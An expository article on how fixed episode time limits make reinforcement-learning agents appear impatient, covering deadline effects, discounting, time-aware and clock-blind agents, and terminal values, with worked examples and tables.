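# Episode time limits and deadlines as a source of apparent impatience in learned agents

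## Episodes, deadlines and what it means to be patient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, which are separate runs of the agent in its environment, and the environment resets after each one. Many episodes end after a fixed number of steps, and an agent trained under such a limit may change its behaviour as the end approaches. It may choose a small reward over a larger but later one, take risks that it avoided earlier, or give up on anything whose reward comes late. This looks like impatience, but even an agent that gives a reward the same weight whenever it comes will behave this way if the later reward would fall after the episode ends.

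### A robot at a fork

Suppose a simulated robot stands at a fork. On the left is a coin worth 1 unit, which it can pick up on the current step. On the right, a corridor leads to a coin worth 3 units, which it would reach five steps later. Whichever way it goes, a door shuts behind it, and there is nothing else to earn.

The state is the agent's situation, here the robot's position. An action is a move the agent can make, here left or right. The reward is a number the environment gives after each step: 1 for the small coin, 3 for the large one, and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the total reward from the present step onwards, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the average return. Many learning methods also keep a value function, which is the agent's estimate of the return from a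 given state. With no time limit and no discounting, the value of the fork is 3, because a robot there can still go right and collect the large coin.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the same vocabulary to text generation by language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. An episode is one full response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The reward, such as a mark for a correct answer, typically comes once, at the end.

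### Two ways to add up reward

Rewards that arrive at different times have to go into one sum, and the discount factor fixes their relative weights. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The usual symbol for the one that designers set in training is γ. Write R₀ for the reward on the present step, R₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. Without a time limit the return is

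G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

This sum has no last term, so in general γ must stay below 1. Otherwise a reward of 1 per step and a reward of 2 per step would both add up to infinity, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. With γ = 0.99, the first adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the second to 200.

Now suppose that the episode stops at step T and that the agent is at step t. The remaining steps, h = T − t, are those left after the present one, and the return ends with them:

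G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γʰRₕ

A sum of h + 1 finite numbers is finite whatever γ is, so γ = 1 is allowed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, and add that practitioners often still keep γ below 1 to give short-term rewards more priority. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats that priority as a distortion. It calls the systematic tilt towards early reward "discounting bias" and lists its absence among the advantages of the finite sum. Language-model training mostly does not use discounting. Yang and colleagues say γ = 1 is the standard setting because responses have finite length.

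Discounting and time limits both keep the far future from counting for much. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a task without end, 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, with a role in guarantees about an algorithm's performance analogous to that of the length of a fixed episode. The effective horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and a little over three when γ is 0.7.

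The weights themselves are quite different, however. With γ = 0.7 and no time limit, rewards from the present step onwards have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17 and so on, never reaching 0. For an agent that does not discount and has four steps left after the present one, the weights are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, followed by 0s. One step later, the discounting agent has the same list of weights, because each weight depends only on how far the reward is from the present. The other agent's list has one fewer 1, because its deadline is fixed and is now one step closer.

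Under a fixed time limit, the best action in the same state can change as time runs down. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, which gives a reward of −1 on every further step. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. The agent therefore spends nearly the whole episode waiting, which shows that a deadline does not always lead to haste. To follow this plan, the agent needs some indication of the time. An agent whose input includes the number of steps left is called time-aware, and for it "A with one step left" and "A with ten steps left" are different states.

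### Termination and truncation

Designers impose time limits to keep an agent from wandering in circles forever and to expose it to more varied situations through frequent restarts. Whether the agent should take the limit into account depends on what kind of ending the limit is.

Termination is an end that is part of the task, such as a fall or a reached goal, after which there is no more reward. Truncation is an end imposed from outside on a task that could have continued. Gymnasium, a standard library of environments for reinforcement learning, has a separate signal for each. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent may cross the line on a course that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects its reward. If the finish is a truncation,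 the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, so it loses some reward within the set laps but drives the last stretch more safely.

Towers and colleagues define termination by the state the agent has reached and truncation by the clock. That works for most environments but leaves it unclear how to classify the end of a task that really does last a fixed time. Documentation from the Farama Foundation, the organisation behind Gymnasium, instead distinguishes the two by whether the end is part of the task. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a time limit built into the task counts as a termination, and the state must then include the time remaining. Its *Handling Time Limits* contrasts this with a practical limit placed on an endless task without the agent's knowledge. The same page also lists a robot's straying out of bounds as a possible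 truncation, so truncation doesn't require a time limit.

The Foundation's distinction is more useful for studying deadlines. If an agent's task is to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps, the limit is a real deadline, and a reckless lunge on the last step is correct. The same lunge is a mistake if the task is to keep walking and the limit exists only so that training can restart. The distinction also determines what value training code should give to the last state of an episode, and code that treats every time limit as a termination makes an agent more short-sighted.

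### One unit now or three units later

Suppose the robot at the fork is time-aware, does not discount, and has four steps left after the present one. The large coin is five steps away, so the robot would reach it one step after the episode ends. Going right therefore earns 0 and going left earns 1, so the robot takes the small coin.

A second robot at the same fork has unlimited time but, unlike the first, discounts future rewards: each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.7. We call this number δ, the discount factor that governs an agent's choices, to distinguish it from γ, the one a designer sets in the training code. Five steps of delay reduce the large coin's value to 3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.50, which is less than the small coin's value of 1, so the second robot also takes the small coin.

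The two robots make the same choice for different reasons. The first robot's deadline comes before it could collect the large coin, and the second discounts the large coin too steeply to wait for it. An observer who sees only the choice and doesn't know about the first robot's deadline would have to conclude that both robots discount steeply. The break-even point is where 3 × δ⁵ = 1, at a δ of about 0.80, so the observer would place both robots below that figure, even though the first robot's δ is 1.

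Further choices by time-aware robots, with different amounts of time left, bring the difference out:

| Steps left after the present one | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | takes 1 | takes 1 | takes 1 |
| 5 | takes 3 | takes 3 | takes 1 |
| 40 | takes 3 | takes 3 | takes 1 |
| no limit | takes 3 | takes 3 | takes 1 |

With four steps left, every robot takes the small coin, so we can't infer δ from the choice. With five or more steps left, the robot with δ = 0.7 still takes the small coin, while the others go for the large one. The robot with δ = 0.9 values the large coin at about 1.77, so it makes the same choice as the robot that does not discount. A single choice can show only whether an agent's δ is above or below 0.80, and only when the later reward would arrive in time. The experiments that separate a deadline from a time preference build on comparisons like these.

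### What "impatient" can mean

People who call a trained agent impatient may mean a discount factor in the training objective, a lasting disposition of the trained policy, or a response to how much time is left.

The discount factor in the objective, γ, is part of the training set-up, and it often shapes the policy. A robot trained at the fork with γ = 0.7 and no time limit will, if learning goes well, learn to take the small coin. But γ doesn't measure how patient the finished agent is. If training never offers a choice between sooner and later rewards, a low γ can't teach the agent to prefer sooner ones. The effect can also be narrower than the word "impatience" suggests. Yang and colleagues consider a language model that receives one reward at the end of its response. With γ below 1, a longer response earns a smaller discounted reward, so training would favour short outputs. With γ = 0.999,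 the reward for a correct answer would have a weight of about 0.91 at the first token if the answer were 100 tokens long, and about 0.37 if it were 1,000. They note that this way of controlling length remains largely unexplored. Even if it worked well, learning to write briefly would not teach a model to prefer a small payment today to a larger one next month.

The lasting disposition is time preference, which means giving a reward less weight only because it comes later. The economics paper *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and reserves "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility as such. It traces the mixture of motives back to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 tried to explain why some people save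 and others spend. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," Rae wrote, and he attributed this to the dangers of their occupations. He listed the pull of a pleasure within reach as a separate cause. A sailor who spends his pay because he may drown would have less reason to do so if he took a job ashore.

A deadline effect is a change in an agent's choices caused by the number of steps remaining, with no change in how the agent weighs delay. It could be called time discounting in the broad sense used by Frederick and colleagues, since a reward that would arrive after the episode ends has an expected value of zero, but it is not time preference. The standard economic formula, the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, can represent both deadline effects and time preference. It adds up a person's well-being from the present period to a final period T and discounts each term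 according to its delay. A person with a discount rate of zero (δ = 1) still gives no weight to anything after T.

An agent can be impatient in more than one of these ways at once. The robot with δ = 0.7 and four steps left has two reasons to take the small coin, each sufficient by itself, so removing only one would not change its choice.

The difference matters because a deadline effect disappears when the deadline is extended far enough, while a time preference remains. If the undiscounting robot has forty steps instead of four, it walks down the corridor to the large coin, but the robot with δ = 0.7 still takes the small one. Anyone who tests an agent in short episodes and then uses it in long ones therefore needs to know which of the two caused its behavior, since an agent that never invested during the tests may start to when it has more time. A designer also can't fix the grabbing by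 raising γ if γ is already 1 and the time limit is the cause.

This is fully true only for an agent that can tell how much time it has. An agent trained under short limits without observing the time remaining may have learned to take the small coin at every fork, early or late. Moving the deadline doesn't change its input, so it will keep this habit until it trains again, even though no one set a discount factor below 1.

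## Why an agent that sees the deadline stops investing near the end

The undiscounting robot at the fork took the small coin because it could not reach the large one in time. Most choices near a deadline are less clear. Part of a later payoff may still arrive in time, or a risky move may get the agent to its goal when a careful one would be too slow. The best action then depends on what the agent can do in the remaining steps. The simplest way to work that out is to start with the last step.

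### Working back from the last step

Backward induction is a method for solving a problem with a fixed end by solving its last step first. On the last step h is 0 and nothing later counts, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Call that reward V₀(s), where s is the state. One step earlier, h is 1. Each action now brings an immediate reward and also leads to a state in which the agent will take its last step, and V₀ gives the value of that state. The best action is the one for which the two add up to the most, and the total is V₁(s). The same calculation then gives V₂ from V₁, V₃ from V₂, and so on back to the start of the episode:

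V₀(s) = maxₐ r(s, a)

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + δ · E Vₕ₋₁(s′) ]

Here a is an action, r(s, a) is its expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. If the agent does not discount, δ is 1 and can be omitted.

The best action with h steps left depends on Vₕ₋₁. One step later it depends on Vₕ₋₂, which is generally a different function, so the same state can call for different actions at different times, even when δ = 1. In an endless task with discounting, the agent always has the same amount of future ahead of it, so one value function applies at every step and an action that is best in a state is always best there. Pardo and colleagues picture a time-limited task as a stack of copies of the environment, one for each time step. Each action moves the agent to the next copy, and the episode ends after the last one.

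### An investment that takes ten steps to pay back

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit on every step and can either keep it or spend it on a machine. Each machine adds 0.1 to the agent's reward on every remaining step, but the agent cannot spend this extra reward on more machines.

A machine bought on the last step would never produce anything, so the agent keeps its unit. If one step remains after the current one, a machine would produce once, returning 0.1 for the 1 unit spent. Each further step adds another 0.1, so a machine bought with h steps left returns 0.1 × h in total. An agent that does not discount gains from buying only if 0.1 × h is more than 1, so h must be more than 10.

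| Steps left after the present one (h) | Total return from one machine | Return minus the price | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | +1.0 | buy |
| 11 | 1.1 | +0.1 | buy |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | either |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | keep |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | keep |
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | keep |

In an episode of 21 steps, the best plan is to buy a machine on each of the first ten steps and keep the unit on each of the last eleven. This earns 26.5 units. Never buying earns 21. Buying on every step also earns 21, because the late machines lose as much as the early ones gain.

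The ban on reinvestment simplifies the arithmetic but does not change when the agent stops investing. Early machines would be worth more if the agent could use their income to buy further machines. But a machine bought with eleven steps left produces all its income when ten or fewer steps remain, and by then no investment makes a profit.

The machines cost and yield the same after that point as before, so an observer who arrived late and did not know about the deadline could easily blame steep discounting. Real discounting would make the agent stop sooner. With δ = 0.95, a machine returns 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ʰ), which is more than 1 only if h is at least 15. That agent stops buying with fourteen steps left, partly because of the deadline and partly because of its time preference.

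*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that researchers sometimes prefer the undiscounted finite sum of rewards when a task has a known endpoint or a fixed duration. In such a task, the agent is right to stop buying machines near the end, because they will be worthless once the task is over.

### How a learning agent arrives at the same policy

Backward induction requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start. Many learning methods instead use bootstrapping, which means updating one value estimate with another. Suppose a time-aware agent with h steps left moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r. Under Pardo and colleagues' rule, it shifts its estimate of Vₕ(s) towards r + γVₕ₋₁(s′), or towards r alone if that was the last step. Estimates for the last step depend only on observed rewards.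 Once they are accurate, the estimates for the step before can become accurate too, and so on backwards. The agent can therefore learn the backward-induction policy without reasoning explicitly about the end.

The simplest way to make an agent time-aware is to include time in the state. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, showed that this works but is inefficient, because it ignores what is known about the structure of the environment. An agent that has seen a machine produce 0.1 with twelve steps left would have to relearn this for eleven steps left. If the environment behaves the same way at all times, a single observed step can update the estimates for many values of h. According to Pardo and colleagues, Harada's algorithm does this, but their own method does not because they also allow rewards and transitions to change with time. They credit Harada with first showing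 in reinforcement learning that a notion of time matters in time-limited problems, and say later researchers largely overlooked this result.

*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that also learn a separate value function for each number of future steps. The value function for horizon h bootstraps from the one for h − 1, or from a shorter one, and never from itself. A fixed horizon produces a deadline effect only if the number of steps left counts down. If the horizon instead moves forward with the agent, the agent never changes its behaviour. An agent that always chose as if nine steps remained would never buy a machine, and one that always chose as if eleven remained would buy one on every step.

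Pardo and colleagues trained time-aware agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, by adding the remaining time to the agents' input. In a task where the agent balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps, its value estimates fell as time ran out. The estimates followed a straight line with γ = 1 and an exponential curve with γ = 0.99, as the finite sums do.

Pardo and colleagues showed the effect on choices in a smaller experiment. The agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0, and the episode lasts three steps. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and gave it a separate table of values for each time step. It learned to go to the nearest goal if it had time to get there and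 otherwise to stand still. Each move is an investment of 1 unit, and the agent stopped investing when it could no longer reach a goal in time. Discounting can't explain this, because the discount factor γ was 0.99. With that discount factor, going to the 20-unit goal from two moves away still has a net value of about 18 units.

### Waiting for the last moment

So far, the deadline has made agents give up on later rewards. It can also make them wait, as in the two-state task described earlier, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem. In that task, a jump earns a reward of 1 and then brings a penalty of 1 on every further step.

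With no discounting and h steps left after the current one, jumping earns 1 − h. On the last step the agent should jump, because it earns 1 and all the penalties would fall after the limit. On the step before, it should stay, because jumping immediately earns 0 and waiting until the last step to jump earns 1. It should stay on every earlier step for the same reason.

With the machines, the deadline made investing less attractive by cutting off later gains, whereas in the Last Moment problem it makes jumping more attractive by cutting off later penalties. An agent near a deadline can look hasty, lazy or patient, depending on which consequences the deadline cuts off.

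Now remove the time limit and let the agent discount. Jumping at once is worth

1 − (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1 − δ/(1 − δ),

which is positive only if δ is below 0.5. An agent with a δ below 0.5 jumps immediately, since waiting would only shrink the gain. With a δ above 0.5 it never jumps, since the penalties outweigh the reward. An observer who thought the task was endless and watched the first 99 steps of a 100-step episode would conclude that δ was above 0.5. On seeing the last step, the same observer would have to conclude that it was below 0.5. No constant discount factor explains both. An agent with a δ of exactly 0.5 would be indifferent between jumping and staying, so it might happen to behave this way, but it would have no reason to jump on the last step rather than any other.

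With the limit in place, every time-aware agent with a δ above 0.5 waits and then jumps. This pattern is good evidence that the agent is responding to a deadline, but it is little help in estimating how much the agent discounts, since δ = 0.6 and δ = 1 lead to the same behaviour.

### Taking risks when time is short

Deadlines also affect how much risk is worth taking. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars task, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, with an exit nine slots ahead. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of moving up one slot. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. The description doesn't cover the other 10% of overtaking attempts, so the calculation below assumes that the car stays where it is.

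Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and has one move left (h = 0). Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.80 and queuing with probability 0.50, so the agent should overtake. With two moves left (h = 1), queuing first is better. It succeeds half the time, and if it fails the agent can still overtake on its last move, so the total chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because the car can't try again after a crash.

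The table gives the chance of reaching the exit if the agent makes the move shown and then plays as well as possible.

| Moves left, counting the present one | One slot away: queue | One slot away: overtake | Two slots away: queue | Two slots away: overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.400 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.838 |

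From two slots away, the agent should start taking risks earlier, with three moves left. With one move left, it cannot reach the exit, so its choice makes no difference. The assumption about the missing 10% matters little, because an agent one slot away would still do best to queue with two moves left and overtake with one, even if those attempts also ended in collisions or also moved the car forward.

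The agent's attitude to risk is the same throughout, since it always picks the move that gives it the best chance of reaching the exit. With unlimited time and no discounting, it would never overtake, because a car that stays in the queue eventually reaches the exit. With discounting but no time limit, a driver one slot away would overtake if its δ were below about 0.86, but it would make the same choice in that position however long it had been driving.

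The time-aware PPO agent learned to adjust its overtaking to the remaining time and the distance. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues state that γ was 1, so discounting in the training objective did not contribute to this behavior. They also point out that the need to rush depends on luck. A car that moves up quickly may never have to overtake, while one that gets stuck early must overtake to arrive in time. The same policy can therefore look cautious in one run and reckless in another.

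Farhi's *R2L* (2025) found a switch similar to the one in those 2017 and 2018 experiments. It trained a Q-learning agent to cross a grid of 25 junctions with random travel times. The agent was trained to maximise its chance of arriving within a time budget, and its input included the time left. At the central junction, the learned policy took a shorter route, which Farhi describes as potentially riskier, when less than about 17 units of time were left. With more time, it took a longer and more reliable route. The discount factor was 0.99 at every budget, so a change in discounting could not have caused the switch. The threshold of 17 is specific to that grid and its randomly generated travel times.

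### The photo finish

The best-known example of a deadline effect in a learned agent comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it in episodes of 300 steps, with the remaining time in its input. An episode ended early if the robot's body dropped below a height of 0.7 metres. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish", after runners who lunge for the line. This gained it some extra distance, but it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

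The lunge follows the same logic as the jump in the Last Moment problem, since the gain comes before the limit and the loss would come after it. Its timing suggests that the robot did care about later reward, although the lunge alone looks like the act of an agent that cares only about the next few steps. Such an agent would have no reason to save the lunge for the end, but this robot hopped steadily until a fall could no longer reduce its reward, both with γ = 0.99 and with γ = 1.

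Later work on real robots has used time limits to control pace. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that has to reach a target within a given time. In training, success is judged only at the end of the episode, so the robot gains nothing by arriving early and can choose its own path and gait. The paper also reports that making the reward depend on time was critical to learning these more complex behaviours. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a high-level controller passes time commands to the robot's separate movement skills. Replacing these commands with a fixed time made the system perform worse on longer courses, where the robot has to move fast over simple obstacles and slow down in risky places. Neither experiment was designed to study impatience, but both show that a deadline doesn't have to make a robot hurry.

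### Giving credit for what comes after the deadline

The photo finish is a fault if the robot is supposed to keep going after the deadline. The decision to stop buying machines is also a fault if the machines would keep producing after the deadline.

An end value corrects this by giving the agent credit at the deadline for investments whose returns would have come later. Backward induction then starts from that credit instead of from zero. Suppose each machine earns a credit of K units at the end of the episode. Buying a machine with h steps left is then worthwhile if 0.1 × h + K is more than 1. With K = 0.5, the agent keeps buying until five steps are left. With any K above 1, it buys on every step, including the last.

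The right value of K depends on what would happen after the deadline. If the machines would run for another 40 steps, an agent that does not discount should get a credit of 4 for each machine. If they would run forever, no finite credit is large enough for such an agent, but discounting makes the sum finite. With δ = 0.95, a machine's future output is worth 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1.9 units. If K is 1.9, a machine bought with h steps left returns 1.9 × (1 − 0.95ʰ) before the deadline and 1.9 × 0.95ʰ through the credit. The total is 1.9 whatever h is, so the agent buys on every step, just as it would with no deadline.

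Energy planners face this problem routinely. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (Schmidt, 2025) models a European power system with wind power, solar power and long-duration storage over one year, in twelve monthly stages. The model calculates its plan by optimisation rather than learning it by trial and error, but it balances the same two terms, the cost of the present stage and the expected cost of all later ones. After the twelfth month, the second term is zero. Schmidt explains that without a correction, the model would empty the storage because keeping energy back would bring no benefit.

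Schmidt's remedy is to let the planner choose the storage level at the start of the year and then heavily penalize any deviation from that level at the end. Schmidt acknowledges that this is a coarse approximation of what stored energy is worth after the last month and that it may bias earlier decisions. An end value that is too high causes the opposite mistake. If the machines become worthless at the deadline, an agent that expects a credit of 4 for each will keep buying to the end, and it loses 5.5 units in the 21-step episode as a result.

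### When a deadline changes nothing

A deadline makes no difference to a choice if all the consequences of each option fall before it. At the fork, for example, any time beyond the five steps needed to reach the large coin is irrelevant. A distant deadline also makes very little difference to an agent that discounts steeply. With δ = 0.7, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of less than 0.001, so losing it hardly matters.

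The best action may stay the same even when the deadline cuts off valuable rewards. In the pole-balancing task, the value of the agent's situation falls on every step because fewer rewards remain, but for nearly the whole episode the best action is still to keep the pole upright. The deadline changes the best action only when it lowers the value of that action so much more than the value of another that their ranking reverses.

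*How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on energy storage, gives a way to test whether a planning period is long enough that the conditions at its end do not affect the decisions needed now. The paper calls such a period a forecast horizon. The planner solves the same scheduling problem twice, once with the storage forced to finish at the lowest level it could reach and once at the highest. If the two solutions agree on how much energy is in storage at the end of the period those decisions cover, the whole planning period is a forecast horizon. If no two solutions agree on that amount, it is not a forecast horizon.

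The same idea applies to the machines. On the first step of the 21-step episode, the agent should buy a machine even if machines are worthless at the end, and any credit for them strengthens the case, so the deadline doesn't affect that decision. With nine steps left, the agent should keep its unit if machines end up worthless but buy if each earns a credit of more than 0.1, so that decision depends on what happens after the episode stops.

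## What an agent learns when it cannot see the clock

The time-aware agents described so far could see how many steps they had left, but many trained agents cannot. Their task still ends at a fixed step, with no reward afterward, but a situation with ten steps left looks the same to them as one with ninety. Researchers call it state aliasing when situations that differ in a relevant way look identical to the agent.

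An agent that cannot observe how much time remains can't wait until the end of an episode to hurry. It has to settle on one way of acting in each situation and use it throughout the episode.

Suppose an agent can buy the machines that cost 1 unit and add 0.1 on every remaining step, but it can't see the time or the number of machines it owns, which would reveal the time. In the 21-step episode it has ten steps left on average, so a machine bought at a random moment returns 1.0 on average, the same as its price. The agent earns 21 units on average no matter how often it buys, while a time-aware agent earns 26.5. In a 15-step episode the average return falls to 0.7, so the agent does best by never buying, even though a machine bought on the first step would return 1.4. In a 31-step episode the average return is 1.5, so the agent buys on every step, including the last ten, when each purchase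 loses money.

### A deadline that looks like chance

Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without a clock can only treat the time limit as part of the environment's randomness, as if every state carried some chance of ending the episode. This apparent chance depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, it sees that state T times per episode and the episode ends after one of those visits, so the chance of ending there appears to be 1/T. If it always leaves on the first step and the episode never ends there, the chance appears to be zero.

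The apparent chance that an episode will end depends on how the agent behaves. If an agent spends the first 50 steps of a 100-step episode in one room and the last 50 in another, it will learn that the episode never ends in the first room and has a 1 in 50 chance of ending on each step in the second. The rooms differ only in when the agent visits them, so reversing the order would swap these estimates.

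The apparent hazard therefore shifts during training as the agent's behavior changes. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, and Pardo and colleagues argue that hidden time limits make that stored experience outdated.

Sometimes an agent that cannot see the clock cannot learn to do as well as one that can, however long it trains. In the Last Moment problem, the agent should wait and jump only on the last step, which earns 1. Pardo and colleagues give the best strategy for an agent that cannot tell which step it is on. With two steps, it should jump half the time, which earns 0.25 on average. With more than two, the penalties for jumping early outweigh the chance of jumping at the right time, so it should never jump and earns nothing.

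### Why a chance of stopping works like a discount

An agent that may not be around to collect a later reward has reason to give it less weight, even if it doesn't mind waiting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out that if the risk of losing the reward is known and constant, a risk-neutral recipient should discount exponentially, as a constant discount factor does. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest in proportion to the borrower's chance of default per unit of time.

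In reinforcement learning, a constant risk of termination is exactly equivalent to discounting. Suppose the episode has a 1% chance of stopping after every step. The probability that it lasts long enough for the agent to collect a reward d steps away is 0.99ᵈ. An agent that faces this risk and does not discount therefore gives every reward the same weight as an agent that faces no risk and has γ = 0.99. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that the two agents assign the same value to every action under every policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the observation to work by Derman in 1970. On this view, an endless task with discounting is a task that almost surely stops, at a random time with no upper limit.

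The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, consider a learner that does not know how long each episode will last, such as an online platform whose visitors may leave at any moment. The learner collects the n-th step's reward only if the episode lasts at least n steps, so maximising average total reward is the same as maximising a discounted sum in which the n-th reward is weighted by the probability of lasting that long. If that probability falls linearly with n, the discount curve is also a straight line.

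### Two discount curves from one deadline

A hidden deadline works in a similar way, except that the episode's length is fixed and the agent doesn't know where it is in the episode. If each state is equally likely to occur at every step of a T-step episode, then in any state the number of steps left is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T − 1. The weight the agent learns to give later rewards depends on its learning method.

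Some agents learn from full returns: they record the total reward that followed each visit to a state and average those totals. This is known as the Monte Carlo method. A reward d steps away arrives only if at least d steps are left, which is true in T − d of the T cases. Its weight is therefore

(T − d)/T for d up to T, and 0 beyond that.

Other agents bootstrap one step at a time, leaving out the value of the next state only if the episode has stopped. It stops after one visit in T, so without discounting the estimate settles at

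V(s) = r + (1 − 1/T) · V(s′).

The value of the next state contains the same factor, and so does the value of the state after that. A reward d steps away ends up with a weight of

(1 − 1/T)ᵈ,

which is ordinary exponential discounting with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T. For T = 100 and d = 50, the agent that learns from full returns gives the reward a weight of 0.50, and the bootstrapping agent gives it about 0.61. If the designer also sets a γ below 1, both weights shrink by a further factor of γᵈ.

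The curves differ because bootstrapping doesn't account for elapsed time. After 50 steps of a 100-step episode, the agent will have at most 49 steps left once it reaches the next state. But the value it uses for that state is an average over all points of the episode, including the beginning, so the estimate in each update is too high.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) gives the general account of this. Its example is a maze where a colour at the start tells the agent which way to turn at a junction at the far end. The junction looks the same whatever the colour was, so one-step bootstrapping merges its two versions into a single state from which turning up succeeds half the time. Full returns still link each start to what actually followed it. Methods that look several steps ahead before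 bootstrapping fall between the two.

The choice of learning method can change what the agent does. In the fork example, the robot can take 1 unit on the spot or 3 units five steps away. Suppose it may find itself at the fork, or anywhere along the corridor, at any point in a seven-step episode. With full returns, the large coin is worth 3 × 2/7 ≈ 0.86, so the robot always takes the small one, even when it has time to reach the other. For an agent without a clock, this is a better rule than always heading for the large coin. But with one-step bootstrapping, the estimated value of the large coin is 3 × (6/7)⁵ ≈ 1.39, so the robot always heads for it, even though it gets there in only two cases out of seven.

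In a 100-step episode, both robots go right every time, because the large coin keeps about 95% of its weight. They lose out only if they reach the fork with fewer than five steps left. Typically, an agent that can't see its deadline is mildly impatient throughout the episode, whereas a time-aware agent is patient until the deadline starts to matter and then changes its behaviour sharply. The impatience is stronger when the limit is shorter. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a reward ten steps away loses only 1% of its weight, but with a limit of three, a single step of delay removes a third.

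### Impatience that grows with delay

People and animals also depart from exponential discounting, but in the opposite direction from the agent that learns from full returns. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. A hyperbolic curve, which gives a reward at delay d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), produces this pattern because each further day of delay reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the day before.

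Sozou showed that such a curve can be a sensible response to not knowing how dangerous the world is. Suppose that half of all environments are perfectly safe and the other half have a 2% chance of stopping at each step. The average hazard starts at 1%, then falls because lasting longer is evidence that an environment is safe. After 50 steps, about two thirds of the dangerous environments have stopped and all the safe ones are still running, so the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.5%.

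To get an exactly hyperbolic curve, the possible hazards λ have to follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The probability of surviving until time t is then

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes the same process as learning: the expected hazard falls as time passes without a stop.

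Under a fixed time limit, by contrast, an episode that has run for another 50 steps is closer to its end, so the hazard of the full-return curve rises as 1/(T − d). With T = 100, the chance of stopping on the next step is 1% at first, 2% after 50 further steps and 10% after 90. The table compares the three curves, with k set to 0.01 so that all of them start at a hazard of about 1%.

| Delay in steps | Full returns, T = 100 | One-step bootstrapping, T = 100 | Uncertain constant hazard, k = 0.01 |
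|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

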